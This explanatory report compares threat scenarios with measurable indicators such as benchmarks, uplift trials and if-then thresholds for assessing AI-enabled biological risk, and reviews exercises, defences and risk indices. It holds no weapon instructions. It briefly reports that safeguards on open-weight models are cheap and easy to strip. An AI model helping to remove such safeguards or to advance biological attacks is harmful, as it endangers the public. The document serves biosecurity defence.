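# Measurable Indicators and Threat Scenarios in Assessing AI-Enabled Biological Risk

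## What biological risk from AI means, and two ways to assess it

Biological risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems increase the likelihood or severity of deliberate attacks with disease-causing organisms or toxins. The same systems help researchers find drugs and diagnose disease, so governments and AI developers have to decide how much of these systems' capabilities to make available, to whom, and with what safeguards.

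They decide on incomplete evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, finds that leading systems match or exceed specialists on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that the effect on real risk remains very uncertain. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from 2026, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said scientists had no consensus yet on the level of risk, and he thought scientists and policymakers were unprepared for it.

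Some assessors describe who might attack and how, then work out what AI would change. Others measure what AI systems can do and agree in advance how to respond to each result. Both approaches require an understanding of how AI could affect biological risk.

### Language models and biological tools

The two kinds of AI system that matter here are language models and biological tools. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a general system that works in text and can advise a user or operate other software. A biological tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, for example to predict the shape of a protein or propose a new DNA sequence. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew this distinction early and suggested that language models might remove some of the barriers that past weapons programmes faced. Halstead, in *Managing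 Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier rather than lower the skill a misuser needs.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes "lowering barriers to entry" from "raising the ceiling of harm" in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). AI lowers barriers when it gives a person with little training explanations, help with failed experiments and advice on which software to use, even if biology itself does not advance. AI raises the ceiling when it enables a skilled team to make something it could not make before. So far, a raised ceiling is easier to demonstrate on a computer than in a living organism. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, but it infects bacteria rather than people,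 and AI-generated designs often fail when tested.

Researchers disagree about who gains most from AI. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone actors to gain information but still be limited by a lack of practical skill. Organised groups can put the same information to use by pooling skills and equipment. States are already highly capable, so they gain less in relative terms, though a small improvement may matter more for a state than for other actors. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London similarly says that AI amplifies expertise, but does not replace it, in organisations that already have laboratories and scientists (Guardian report, relayed by Digi24 in *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*).

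The two kinds of system also differ in who controls them. The company that runs a language model as an online service can filter requests and close accounts. Most biological tools are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out multi-step work with other software, now make the distinction between language models and biological tools less clear. Biological tools are awkward to use. The user has to pick the right one, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND evaluation in which agents could already do some of the early steps. An agent might therefore let a beginner use a tool made for specialists. The practical effect is mostly unknown, but testing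 the model and the tool separately can miss what they can do together.

### From intent to harm

Causing harm with biology takes several steps. The Frontier Model Forum's classification of safety tests lists six, from having the idea to amplifying the effects of an attack. This section uses four broader stages. The first is planning, which covers the choice of an agent and a method. The second is obtaining materials, including equipment and biological supplies. The third is laboratory work, which turns those materials into a usable agent, and the fourth is release, which exposes victims to the agent.

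Language models can plausibly help with planning, since much of it is finding and combining information. Laboratory work depends more on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. Obtaining materials depends on suppliers, some of whom check their customers.

Ability at one stage of an attack is not by itself a measure of risk, because the attack depends on every stage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of planning well, then a 20% chance of obtaining its materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of an effective release. Its overall chance of success is the product of these, or one in a thousand. An AI system that made the planning perfect would only double that, because planning was never the main obstacle. A system that raised the laboratory figure from 5% to 50% would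 multiply the overall chance by ten. If AI instead made each of the four stages one and a half times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise about fivefold, but a test of any single stage would show only a modest effect.

The later stages can be hard even for a group with money and scientific expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had both, but it failed in ten attempts to attack with biological agents, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Obstacles like these are also points where defenders can intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a pathway from a biological tool through a malicious user to a release, and notes that safeguards can work upstream, by reducing what the tool can do, or downstream, by making a pandemic less likely or less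 severe.

### Scenarios, indicators, uplift and thresholds

A threat scenario describes a possible attack by naming the actor, the agent, how the actor would obtain it and how it would cause harm. Analysts used this kind of reasoning long before chatbots. *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, sorts possible attackers by motive and organisation, from lone individuals to state-backed groups, and pairs them with types of agent and means of delivery. It then rates each combination from "very low" to "very high", using a database of past incidents and the authors' own judgement.

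An indicator is a quantity or rating, measured by a stated procedure, that assessors treat as a sign of biological-risk capability. Many indicators are AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Assessors often compare these scores with an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same tasks. In red-team exercises, people instead probe a system interactively, as someone trying to misuse it might.

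Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift trial measures it by comparing people who have AI access with a control group that has none. The result depends heavily on what the control group may use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), Anthropic at that time compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. They fixed a year because general resources keep improving. If each new model is compared with the previous year's AI, its improvement may look small even as total ability climbs. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes less realistic, because the resources available to an attacker keep changing.

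A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards apply. The Frontier Model Forum found that its member companies had settled on roughly the same threshold, which a system reaches if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. There is no agreed definition of "significantly". The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough without a laboratory and materials, so it treats the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

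That shared threshold includes an actor and a harmful act, so it is itself a simple scenario. Developers then rely largely on indicators to judge whether a model has crossed it. In practice, the two approaches are less separate than their advocates sometimes suggest.

### One release decision, assessed twice

In this invented example, a developer has finished a new language model and wants to sell access to it online. A government office with some say in the release wants to know whether it should go ahead.

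A scenario team brings together biologists, intelligence analysts and police. They imagine a small group with one trained biologist, no laboratory of its own and an interest in a known pathogen. At each stage, they ask what stops the group today, whether the model would remove that obstacle, and what obstacles would remain. They conclude in a written judgement that the model would help the group most with failed experiments, that suppliers' checks on customers would remain the strongest barrier, and that the likelihood of success would rise from "very low" to "low", though they have little confidence in that rating.

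The office now knows which obstacle matters most and can check that suppliers screen their customers. It could also ask the developer to limit detailed laboratory help to vetted users. But it has no clear threshold for a yes-or-no decision, and a second team that imagined a different group might have reached a different answer.

An indicator team instead tests the model against an if-then rule, a commitment to take a stated action if a stated indicator is observed. Before the model was finished, the developer committed to releasing it only with stronger filters and monitoring if it beat the expert baseline on at least two of three benchmarks. The model scores 71% on the first, where experts score 60%, beats them narrowly on the second and falls short on the third. The rule therefore applies, and the developer adds the stronger filters and monitoring.

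This approach gives the office figures that it can compare with those of other companies and ask an outside laboratory to reproduce. It also settles what action to take, so nobody has to argue about it afterwards. The figures don't show whether anyone wants to carry out an attack, or whether the group in the scenario would still fail for lack of materials. If the three benchmarks test the wrong skills, the office could follow the rule exactly without protecting anyone.

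One team found a low likelihood and the other found grounds for stronger safeguards, but the two results are compatible because they describe different things. Each team also needed some of the other's kind of work. Whoever wrote the benchmarks must have had a view of what attackers find difficult, and the claim that the model helps with failed experiments can only come from trying the model. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran compares tracking capabilities to a weather forecast, on which risk assessments can build.

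### Release, law and spending

Much confusion comes from using one assessment for decisions that require different information. A release decision concerns how much a single model would change the risk, and developers usually have little time to find out. The decision can rest on precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out dangerous ability, although neither had firm evidence of it. Neither company needed to estimate the chance of an attack to make that decision.

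A law has to cover companies and models that its drafters have never seen, and inspectors have to be able to check compliance. The law need not be about AI. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Such rules apply when someone tries to obtain materials, whichever AI system the buyer may have consulted. To write a good law, legislators need to know which obstacles matter across many possible attacks, and the score of any particular model helps little with that.

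How much to spend on defence depends on the total danger, including the part that has nothing to do with AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, as part of a wider £165 million initiative. Whether that is the right amount also depends on what else the money could buy.

The answers can be opposite and still consistent. Suppose a new model adds almost nothing to what people can already get from freely available ones. Its developer might reasonably conclude that releasing it changes little. But a finance ministry would be wrong to find this reassuring, because the freely available models may already have raised the danger considerably. NSCEB (2024), a paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, advises policymakers to consider the type of tool, the user's skill and the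 user's intent. A release test mostly covers the tool and perhaps the skill. It largely omits intent, which governments have to consider when they set a defence budget.

### A short record of attacks

Biological attacks have been rare. The Combating Terrorism Center counts 38 events involving biological weapons, about 0.02% of the more than 200,000 terrorist events in one global database between 1970 and 2019. A second database it uses lists 107 incidents, so the count depends on what one includes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites published estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year and notes that many of the entries are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. It also cites an analysis of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which only the anthrax letters of 2001 caused deaths, killing five people.

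The Combating Terrorism Center found no evidence of any successful mass-casualty terrorist attack with a contagious agent. This is good news, but it makes the risk difficult to assess. A forecaster who predicted every January that no such attack would happen that year would have been right throughout the period the center reviewed, whether or not the forecasting method was sound. Experiments cannot fill the gap either. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that biology cannot be tested end to end because nobody can run a test in which someone builds a weapon.

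Evidence from the use of AI is just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of possible misuse, none of them an attack, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Indian police have investigated an alleged plot whose members are said to have consulted chatbots about a toxin, but Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent acting on its own has ever started a biological-weapons project.

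## The case for threat scenarios

Biological attacks have been rare and can't be staged for study, so anyone who wants to know how one might unfold has to imagine it. People who favour threat scenarios see them as more than a poor substitute for measurement, because they think nobody can choose a safeguard sensibly without deciding whom it should stop and at which point, and test scores don't answer either question. Scenarios also cover events without precedent, such as a deliberately started pandemic, and give officials something to practise on before a real crisis.

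Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the argument with American oversight of risky biological research, which works largely through conditions on federal grants. Those conditions may prevent an accident in a grant-funded university laboratory, but they are unlikely to stop a lone attacker, who has no reason to apply for a grant. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) later listed five federal schemes for overseeing biological research. Only one, which registers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, applied regardless of who funded the work.

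### Building a scenario, then changing one part

A scenario's author has to describe the actor, the agent, how the actor would obtain it and how it would cause harm in enough detail that somebody could disagree.

In CSET's explainer, Batalis first separates potential attackers with little scientific knowledge from trained scientists. She expects the untrained to attempt a known pathogen or toxin rather than a new one, because information about known agents already exists and a chatbot can make it easier to find and understand. A trained scientist gains little from such help but might use a biological AI tool to design something new. Filters on chatbots therefore mainly affect untrained people, while controls on biological AI tools mainly affect scientists. Batalis adds that the mere belief that chatbots have made biological weapons attainable may lead some people who had never considered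 an attack to try one, an effect that tests of a model would miss.

Her analysis covers the tools of autumn 2023, when she thought beginners were unlikely to use biological tools successfully. AI agents that operate such tools for their users have since weakened that assumption. The scenario is still usable because readers can see which link has changed and infer that controls on biological tools now matter for less skilled actors too.

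The same exercise works with an invented case. Suppose a person with little training wants to make a known toxin, which does not spread from person to person. They ask an online chatbot for advice, have to buy supplies from commercial sellers, and could harm people in one place. The obvious defences are the chatbot company's filters and the sellers' checks on customers. Each row of the table changes only one element of this case.

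| Change to the scenario | Defence that loses value | Defence that gains value |
|---|---|---|
| The actor is a state programme with its own scientists and suppliers | Chatbot filters and customer checks | Intelligence work, and the ability to trace an attack to its source |
| The agent is contagious | An emergency response confined to one place | Early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines |
| The actor works in a laboratory that already holds the agent | Sellers' checks on customers | Staff vetting and stock control |
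| The actor runs an open-weight model at home | The AI company's monitoring and account closures | Checks on materials |
| A legitimate laboratory releases the agent by accident | Deterrence | Safety training and containment |

The row on open-weight models reflects a current problem. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. A defence plan that relies on AI companies to notice suspicious users offers little protection against someone who uses an open-weight model without going through those companies.

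The accident row comes from *Anticipating Biological Risk*, which follows a deliberate attack and a laboratory accident through the same two phases, planning and physical work. An attacker and an honest scientist both need information, materials and laboratory technique, so much of the path is identical and some safeguards serve both cases. Other safeguards fit only one. For example, a government that can reliably trace an outbreak to its source may deter an attacker who fears getting caught, but it can't deter someone from making a mistake.

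CNAS (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers states unlikely to mount large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Terrorists and lone attackers have tried repeatedly but had limited success because the work is hard. The actors most capable of an attack have therefore been the least inclined to attempt one, and much of the worry about AI is that it could make attacks easier for those already willing to carry them out.

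### A fictional pandemic in Munich

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) presented a single scenario to 14 senior figures from government, industry and research at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security. The group included two people from a DNA-synthesis company, the head of the German armed forces' institute of microbiology and a scholar from Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened.

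In the story, a well-funded extremist group in an invented country used biological tools to engineer a contagious virus, obtained its supplies by deception and released the virus. Its members included trained scientists, held apocalyptic beliefs and expected to survive the pandemic. Participants received the story in three instalments. In the first, doctors had found about 55,000 cases and scientists suspected that the virus was engineered. In the second, set a month later, investigators had identified the group. In the third, set a year after that, there had been more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, and vaccination was beginning. For this last instalment, participants acted as members of an international commission of inquiry and had to decide which measures would prevent a similar attack.

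They judged the scenario plausible with current and expected tools. They agreed that AI was lowering barriers and increasing the possible harm, and that existing arrangements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, were not equipped for this. But they saw many points at which governments and companies could intervene, and none of them supported waiting to see what happened. They wanted the developers of biological tools to lead on safeguards, an official international forum to assess the risks, and care not to stifle useful science.

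Participants most favored managed access, which reserves the most powerful tools for users who have shown a legitimate purpose. They thought it would be moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science if done properly. They also supported incentives, such as making research grants conditional on biosecurity. They thought screening built into the tools could work but would be harder to achieve, and one said that today's versions "aren't very good". Codes of conduct seemed easy to adopt, though several participants feared they would be "security theater". Participants disagreed about punishments. They rated controls on training data lowest because so much biological data is already public.

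Participants also disagreed about what stops attackers now. Some held that physical supplies and tacit knowledge would remain obstacles no matter what AI could explain. Participants attributed the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, al Qaeda and similar groups mainly to a lack of scientific expertise or to interception by the authorities, but Aum did have scientific expertise. AI would help a successor a good deal if such groups lacked knowledge that could be written down, but less if they lacked practical skill and competent management. The exercise couldn't settle this because its scenario began with a group that had already succeeded.

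For the same reason, the judgment that the scenario was plausible is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. NTI wrote the scenario and invited the audience. The ratings of safeguards depend less on the scenario's probability, since a measure can be impractical or harmful to science no matter how likely an attack is.

Severance and colleagues then made four recommendations, which don't necessarily reflect the participants' views. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research on safeguards, and governments to set up AI safety institutes whose work covers biology. They want international partners to share good practice through a global platform, and suggest NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum. They also want scientists and security agencies to use AI for defence, for example to spot outbreaks and speed up vaccines. Although the exercise was built entirely on a story,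 participants also hoped that an international forum would discuss "red lines", levels of capability that would trigger intervention, which are close to if-then rules.

### Nine defences for many attackers

A single threat scenario can lead its audience to prepare for only one type of attacker. In *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (Guerra et al., August 2026), RAND tried to avoid this by assessing what different types of actor could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and then where each safeguard would hinder them.

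According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, individuals with few resources might fail because they lack materials or information. Access controls might not stop sophisticated or wealthy groups, including states, so defenders would have to convince them that the drawbacks of an attack would be too great or its benefits too small.

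RAND proposes nine mitigations, meant to work together. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools through measures such as safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. One expands product and customer screening by companies that sell biological precursors. Two aim to detect threats, one by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and the other by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The remaining three are early warning of outbreaks, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response, all of which might deter an attacker.

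A scenario that follows an imagined attacker from one organisation to the next can reveal gaps that even thorough testing of any one company's model would miss. The argument for sharing warnings is based on one such gap. An attacker may deal with several AI companies and suppliers, each of which sees one ambiguous fragment of the attacker's activity, and only someone with access to all the fragments could recognise a pattern.

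Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that produced the report, says nobody knows how fast AI's biological abilities will advance or which actor will try to exploit them first, and that the strategy should hold up across a range of futures. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but she argues for preparing early because some safeguards will take years to build. A government that waits for undeniable evidence won't have them ready when that evidence arrives. This is a serious problem for any if-then rule whose response takes longer to carry out than AI takes to improve.

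Preparing for many attackers has drawbacks. RAND acknowledges that several of the mitigations lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and Axios notes that limits on public data could slow research. RAND and the Munich group also seem to disagree about data controls. Guerra wants tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse, while most of the Munich participants would have rejected data controls or explored them only in very limited contexts. The disagreement is somewhat narrower than this suggests, because the Munich participants objected mainly that the data are already public. They said little about private data or data that nobody has yet produced, where tiered access would be easiest to introduce.

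### Rehearsing decisions, and Dark Winter

The Munich participants spent their last session working out how to prevent another attack. Other exercises put officials in the middle of the crisis. RAND runs a series in which participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and must recommend a response to a sudden development in AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on the sessions that used a biological scenario called "Viral Uplift". They concluded that the government needs better ways to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, earlier warning of outbreaks and stronger intelligence, and they drafted playbooks for using them.

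The best-known exercise of this type, Dark Winter, predates modern AI by two decades. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and its partners held it at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and other former officials played his National Security Council. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in three American cities and infected 3,000 people. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. Over two simulated weeks, they argued about who should get it, whether to restrict travel, and which powers belonged to the states. The exercise ended with a forecast that, without better control, a fourth wave could infect three million people and kill one million.

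The exercise's organisers briefed members of Congress and senior officials, including Vice President Dick Cheney. After the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that autumn, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The letters would probably have led to more spending on biodefence even without the exercise, so nobody can say how much it contributed to that decision. But it had drawn attention to the vaccine shortage before the money became available.

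The dispute that followed was over how many others each infected person would infect. The designers assumed ten. Meltzer and colleagues, in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (2001), used three in their main calculations and found that quarantine and vaccination together could stop an outbreak. Gani and Leach, writing in *Nature* the same year, put the figure for a modern population between about 3.5 and 6. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, who had helped design the exercise, defended their choice in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002). They argued that few people still had immunity and doctors would probably recognise the disease late, so a lower figure would have encouraged false optimism.

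The choice of rate matters a great deal because its effect compounds with every wave. From 3,000 initial infections, a rate of ten gives 30,000 in the second wave, 300,000 in the third and three million in the fourth. A rate of three gives 9,000, then 27,000, then 81,000. An outbreak at the lower rate would still be a national emergency, but officials could more realistically hope to contain it by finding and vaccinating each patient's contacts, without vaccinating everyone.

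Dark Winter's finding about the vaccine stock holds despite this criticism, because 12 million doses could not protect the whole population at either rate. Its forecast of deaths holds up much less well. Scenarios are generally better for showing that something is missing than for estimating how bad the consequences will be.

The Munich report's assumptions are easy to check in the same way. In NTI's model, each infected person at first infected 2.4 others, a figure that its designers took from real outbreaks of a related natural virus. The proportion of infections that became life-threatening, one in ten, was just a premise of the scenario. If it had been one in a hundred, the same number of cases would have caused at most about 8.6 million deaths, rather than the 60 million that participants were shown.

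### Vivid stories and worst cases

Psychologists have a more general reason for distrusting scenarios. Adding detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because more things have to be true at once. But detail also makes the story easier to picture, and people tend to mistake this for likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports this effect among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first, yet the forecasters who considered it gave it the higher probability.

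If an invented plot needs six steps and an assessor gives each an even chance, the probability of the whole plot is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Yet none of the steps sounds far-fetched, and a good writer could make the sequence feel almost inevitable.

Defenders of scenarios can fairly reply that this calculation treats the steps as independent, when a group that manages the first step is probably more capable than average. If the first step stays at 50% but each later one rises to 80% for groups that get that far, the plot succeeds 16% of the time instead of 1.6%. Defenders can add that sensible planners prepare for more than one scenario. If twenty independent plots each had a 1.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 27%. Both replies are correct, but they show how much the answer depends on numbers that a narrative usually leaves out. Some researchers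 now supply these numbers, as the Centre for the Governance of AI has done for a lone attacker.

Scenarios are also hard to refute. If no attack comes, the author can say that it hasn't come yet, or that the warning worked. The best available response to this problem is to test a scenario's parts, such as whether sellers check their customers, how quickly a health service notices an unusual outbreak, or whether a tool does what the scenario requires. The dispute over smallpox was possible only because Dark Winter's designers had stated their number, which made the scenario easier to criticize but more useful than a vaguer one.

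Even sceptics of AI's role tend to ask for better scenarios. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise and accurate threat models, and for analysis of the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, rather than a narrow focus on what AI models can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now also asks developers to write scenarios. Threat scenarios still lack precision, however. Batalis complained in 2024 that there was no comprehensive understanding of which biological outcomes should count as concerning, which makes it hard to rank threats or test safeguards against them.

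The remaining worry is that focusing on worst cases draws attention away from ordinary ones. In a RAND podcast (2026), the presenter says the strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra replies that these are not hard to imagine, since COVID-19 caused about seven million confirmed deaths and the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Those figures show that disease can kill on such a scale, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could cause this deliberately, because both pandemics arose without an attacker.

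*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an article by a bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks, argues that the debate has split between people who expect AI to invent an unstoppable virus and people who dismiss the danger altogether. The article says AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent new ones from nothing or remove an attacker's need for supplies. Near-term risk would therefore look much like the risk from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and the main defence would be the ability to fight known viruses.

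RAND's list is partly compatible with this advice. Early warning and rapid response would help in a natural epidemic as well as after an attack, so money spent on them isn't wasted if the worst case never comes. But outbreak surveillance and new vaccines would do little for a dozen people harmed in a toxin attack on one building, and small attacks make up nearly all of those on record. A government that rehearses only pandemics may never find out whether its hospitals would recognise a poisoning, or whether its police would know whom to call.

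## The case for measurable indicators

In the same month as its Munich exercise, NTI helped run a meeting whose participants gave almost the opposite advice. NTI and RAND brought together about 25 specialists in AI and biosecurity on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants recommended moving from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They also favoured if-then rules based on hazard thresholds, so that governments and developers could act in time even when calculating the full risk is impractical.

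The participants came from governments, companies and research institutions in advanced industrial economies. According to NTI, they included model developers, biosecurity experts and staff of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI. They answered questionnaires beforehand, then held three sessions on risk thresholds and mitigations, research priorities, and ways to share resources. NTI reports that they thought technical experts should agree on definitions of the AI capabilities that would pose unacceptable biological risks, and that these definitions would need political support.

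A workshop summary can show that an idea appealed to a well-informed group, but not how many specialists elsewhere agree or whether indicators work. The hosts also had a stake in the subject, since Sana Zakaria, who co-wrote the summary, works on RAND's own index of biological tools.

The participants did not want to abandon scenarios either. They asked for safe proxy settings in which researchers could test AI tools against possible misuse. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a shorter account of the same workshop, lists strategic scenario planning among the eight actions they proposed. They seem to have objected to using broad scenarios as the basis for deciding when to act.

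### Acting without a full calculation

Outside teams can reproduce an indicator, and assessors can identify a trend by measuring it again a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) charts the growing number of biological tools in this way, and Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found almost as many new tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Others can check that claim without imagining an attacker. However, the count alone reveals little about danger because it includes harmless and hazardous tools alike.

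People who dispute an indicator can say exactly what they dispute, such as the definition of a tool, the choice of test or the threshold. When one expert rates a threat scenario "low" and another rates it "moderate", they may disagree about the attacker, the laboratory or only the meaning of "low", and they may not know which.

An example with invented figures shows the logic behind the Paris participants' point about impractical calculations. Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million a year and would prevent an attack that causes £10 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 0.02% (£2 million divided by £10 billion). Officials may be unable to say whether the chance is 0.1% or 3%, but both are above the break-even point, so they can act without a more precise estimate. People who write an if-then rule do this reasoning in advance. They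 pick an observation that would convince them the risk has probably passed break-even, and they agree on the response before a product launch or a political crisis depends on it.

This works best for cheap safeguards. If the safeguard cost £100 million a year, the break-even probability would be 1%, which is in the middle of the range the experts dispute, so someone would still have to estimate the actual probability.

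Broad precautions can also delay useful research. The vaccine researcher Jason McLellan told a committee of the US National Academies that the developers of AlphaFold 3, a tool that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, had planned to block its use for designing certain viral sequences. He said the block initially shut out expert researchers who wanted to develop a vaccine against mpox, and that they got access after several weeks.

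*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, defends if-then rules on similar grounds. It argues that restrictions based on speculation would slow work on vaccines and other countermeasures, whereas an if-then rule lets research continue until something observable changes. Because such a rule promises restraint until the evidence appears and action once it does, it can appeal both to people who fear overregulation and to people who fear misuse.

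### The National Academies' if-then strategy

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) develops this idea for biological tools. The National Academies are private, non-profit scientific institutions, and the US Department of Defense sponsored the study, according to their *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*.

The report's committee assessed how much AI adds to existing biological capabilities, an increase it writes as ΔAI. It found that this increase depended on the complexity of what was being designed. AI tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, whose effects would probably stay local. They might predict some narrow features related to the severity of the disease a pathogen causes. But no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It thought that developments leading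 to this ability would bring the largest AI-related increase in the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

It therefore recommended that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute watch continuously for signs of change. When a new type of dataset appears, officials would monitor for AI models that could learn a worrying ability from it. If such a model appears, they would watch for the outputs it makes possible and could test it in an isolated computing environment. Once its capability passes a threshold, they would assess the actual risk and decide how to reduce it. The National Academies give four examples.

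| If this appears | Then do this |
|---|---|
| Clear links between viral sequences and severity of disease | Test whether AI models can predict or design severity |
| Good collections of viral genomes linked to data on outbreaks | Look for new AI models of how viruses spread |
| Models that infer from genomes how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more harmful |
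| Models that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate | Assess the risk of weapons development |

The committee starts with data because biological AI depends on it heavily. Most of the underlying rules of biology are unknown, so a model has to find patterns in existing measurements, whereas an AI system can learn chess without new data because the rules are known. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 protein structures in a public database. Collecting such data takes a long time, which may give officials some warning. Computing power would be a less useful indicator because many biological tools need only modest amounts of it.

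The early steps also do little harm if they prove unnecessary. If a new dataset turns out to be useless for training, officials have wasted some time on it, but nobody has lost access to a tool. By contrast, the thresholds that AI developers set for their own models can directly trigger stronger safeguards.

The last step uses threat scenarios. The committee wants assessors to use threat models that cover how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the actors would need, and what defenders could do. The Virginia commentary therefore draws too sharp a contrast between measurable indicators and hypothetical scenarios. In the committee's design, the indicators mostly determine when to do a fuller assessment, and that assessment requires scenarios of who might do what.

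The strategy is not yet a working rule. The table's conditions use words such as "clear", "good" and "predictably" without giving numerical thresholds. The National Academies acknowledge that no method exists for determining how much data a model needs, so nobody can yet say how large a dataset should be before it prompts a warning.

According to the National Academies, researchers also can't single out in advance the data points that would enable a risky prediction without affecting useful ones. Officials would therefore have to watch very broad classes of data, many of which would never lead to anything dangerous. They could still miss private collections, because companies that pay for their own data don't have to deposit them in national repositories.

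The same committee urges the US government to build large, well-organised biological datasets for training AI, which could trigger the committee's own warning indicators. The two positions may be compatible, because an agency that funds a sensitive dataset could plan tests of the resulting models at the same time, and would have more warning than outside observers. Under that arrangement, though, the people promoting a dataset would also have to say what might go wrong with it.

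### Rating 57 biological tools

The committee's examples describe future changes. Officials also need a way to decide which of the many existing tools deserve attention, so RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the procedure.

The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It found 1,131 tools, 890 of them in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through targeted searches. It narrowed these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then to 57 that covered a range of tasks, technical designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

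The team rated these 57 tools on how far their capabilities could help with misuse, and on their maturity and availability. It combined the two ratings into a composite score and used it to sort the tools into three groups. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports 13 red tools, which are of high concern, and 15 amber ones, which need case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 required no immediate action.

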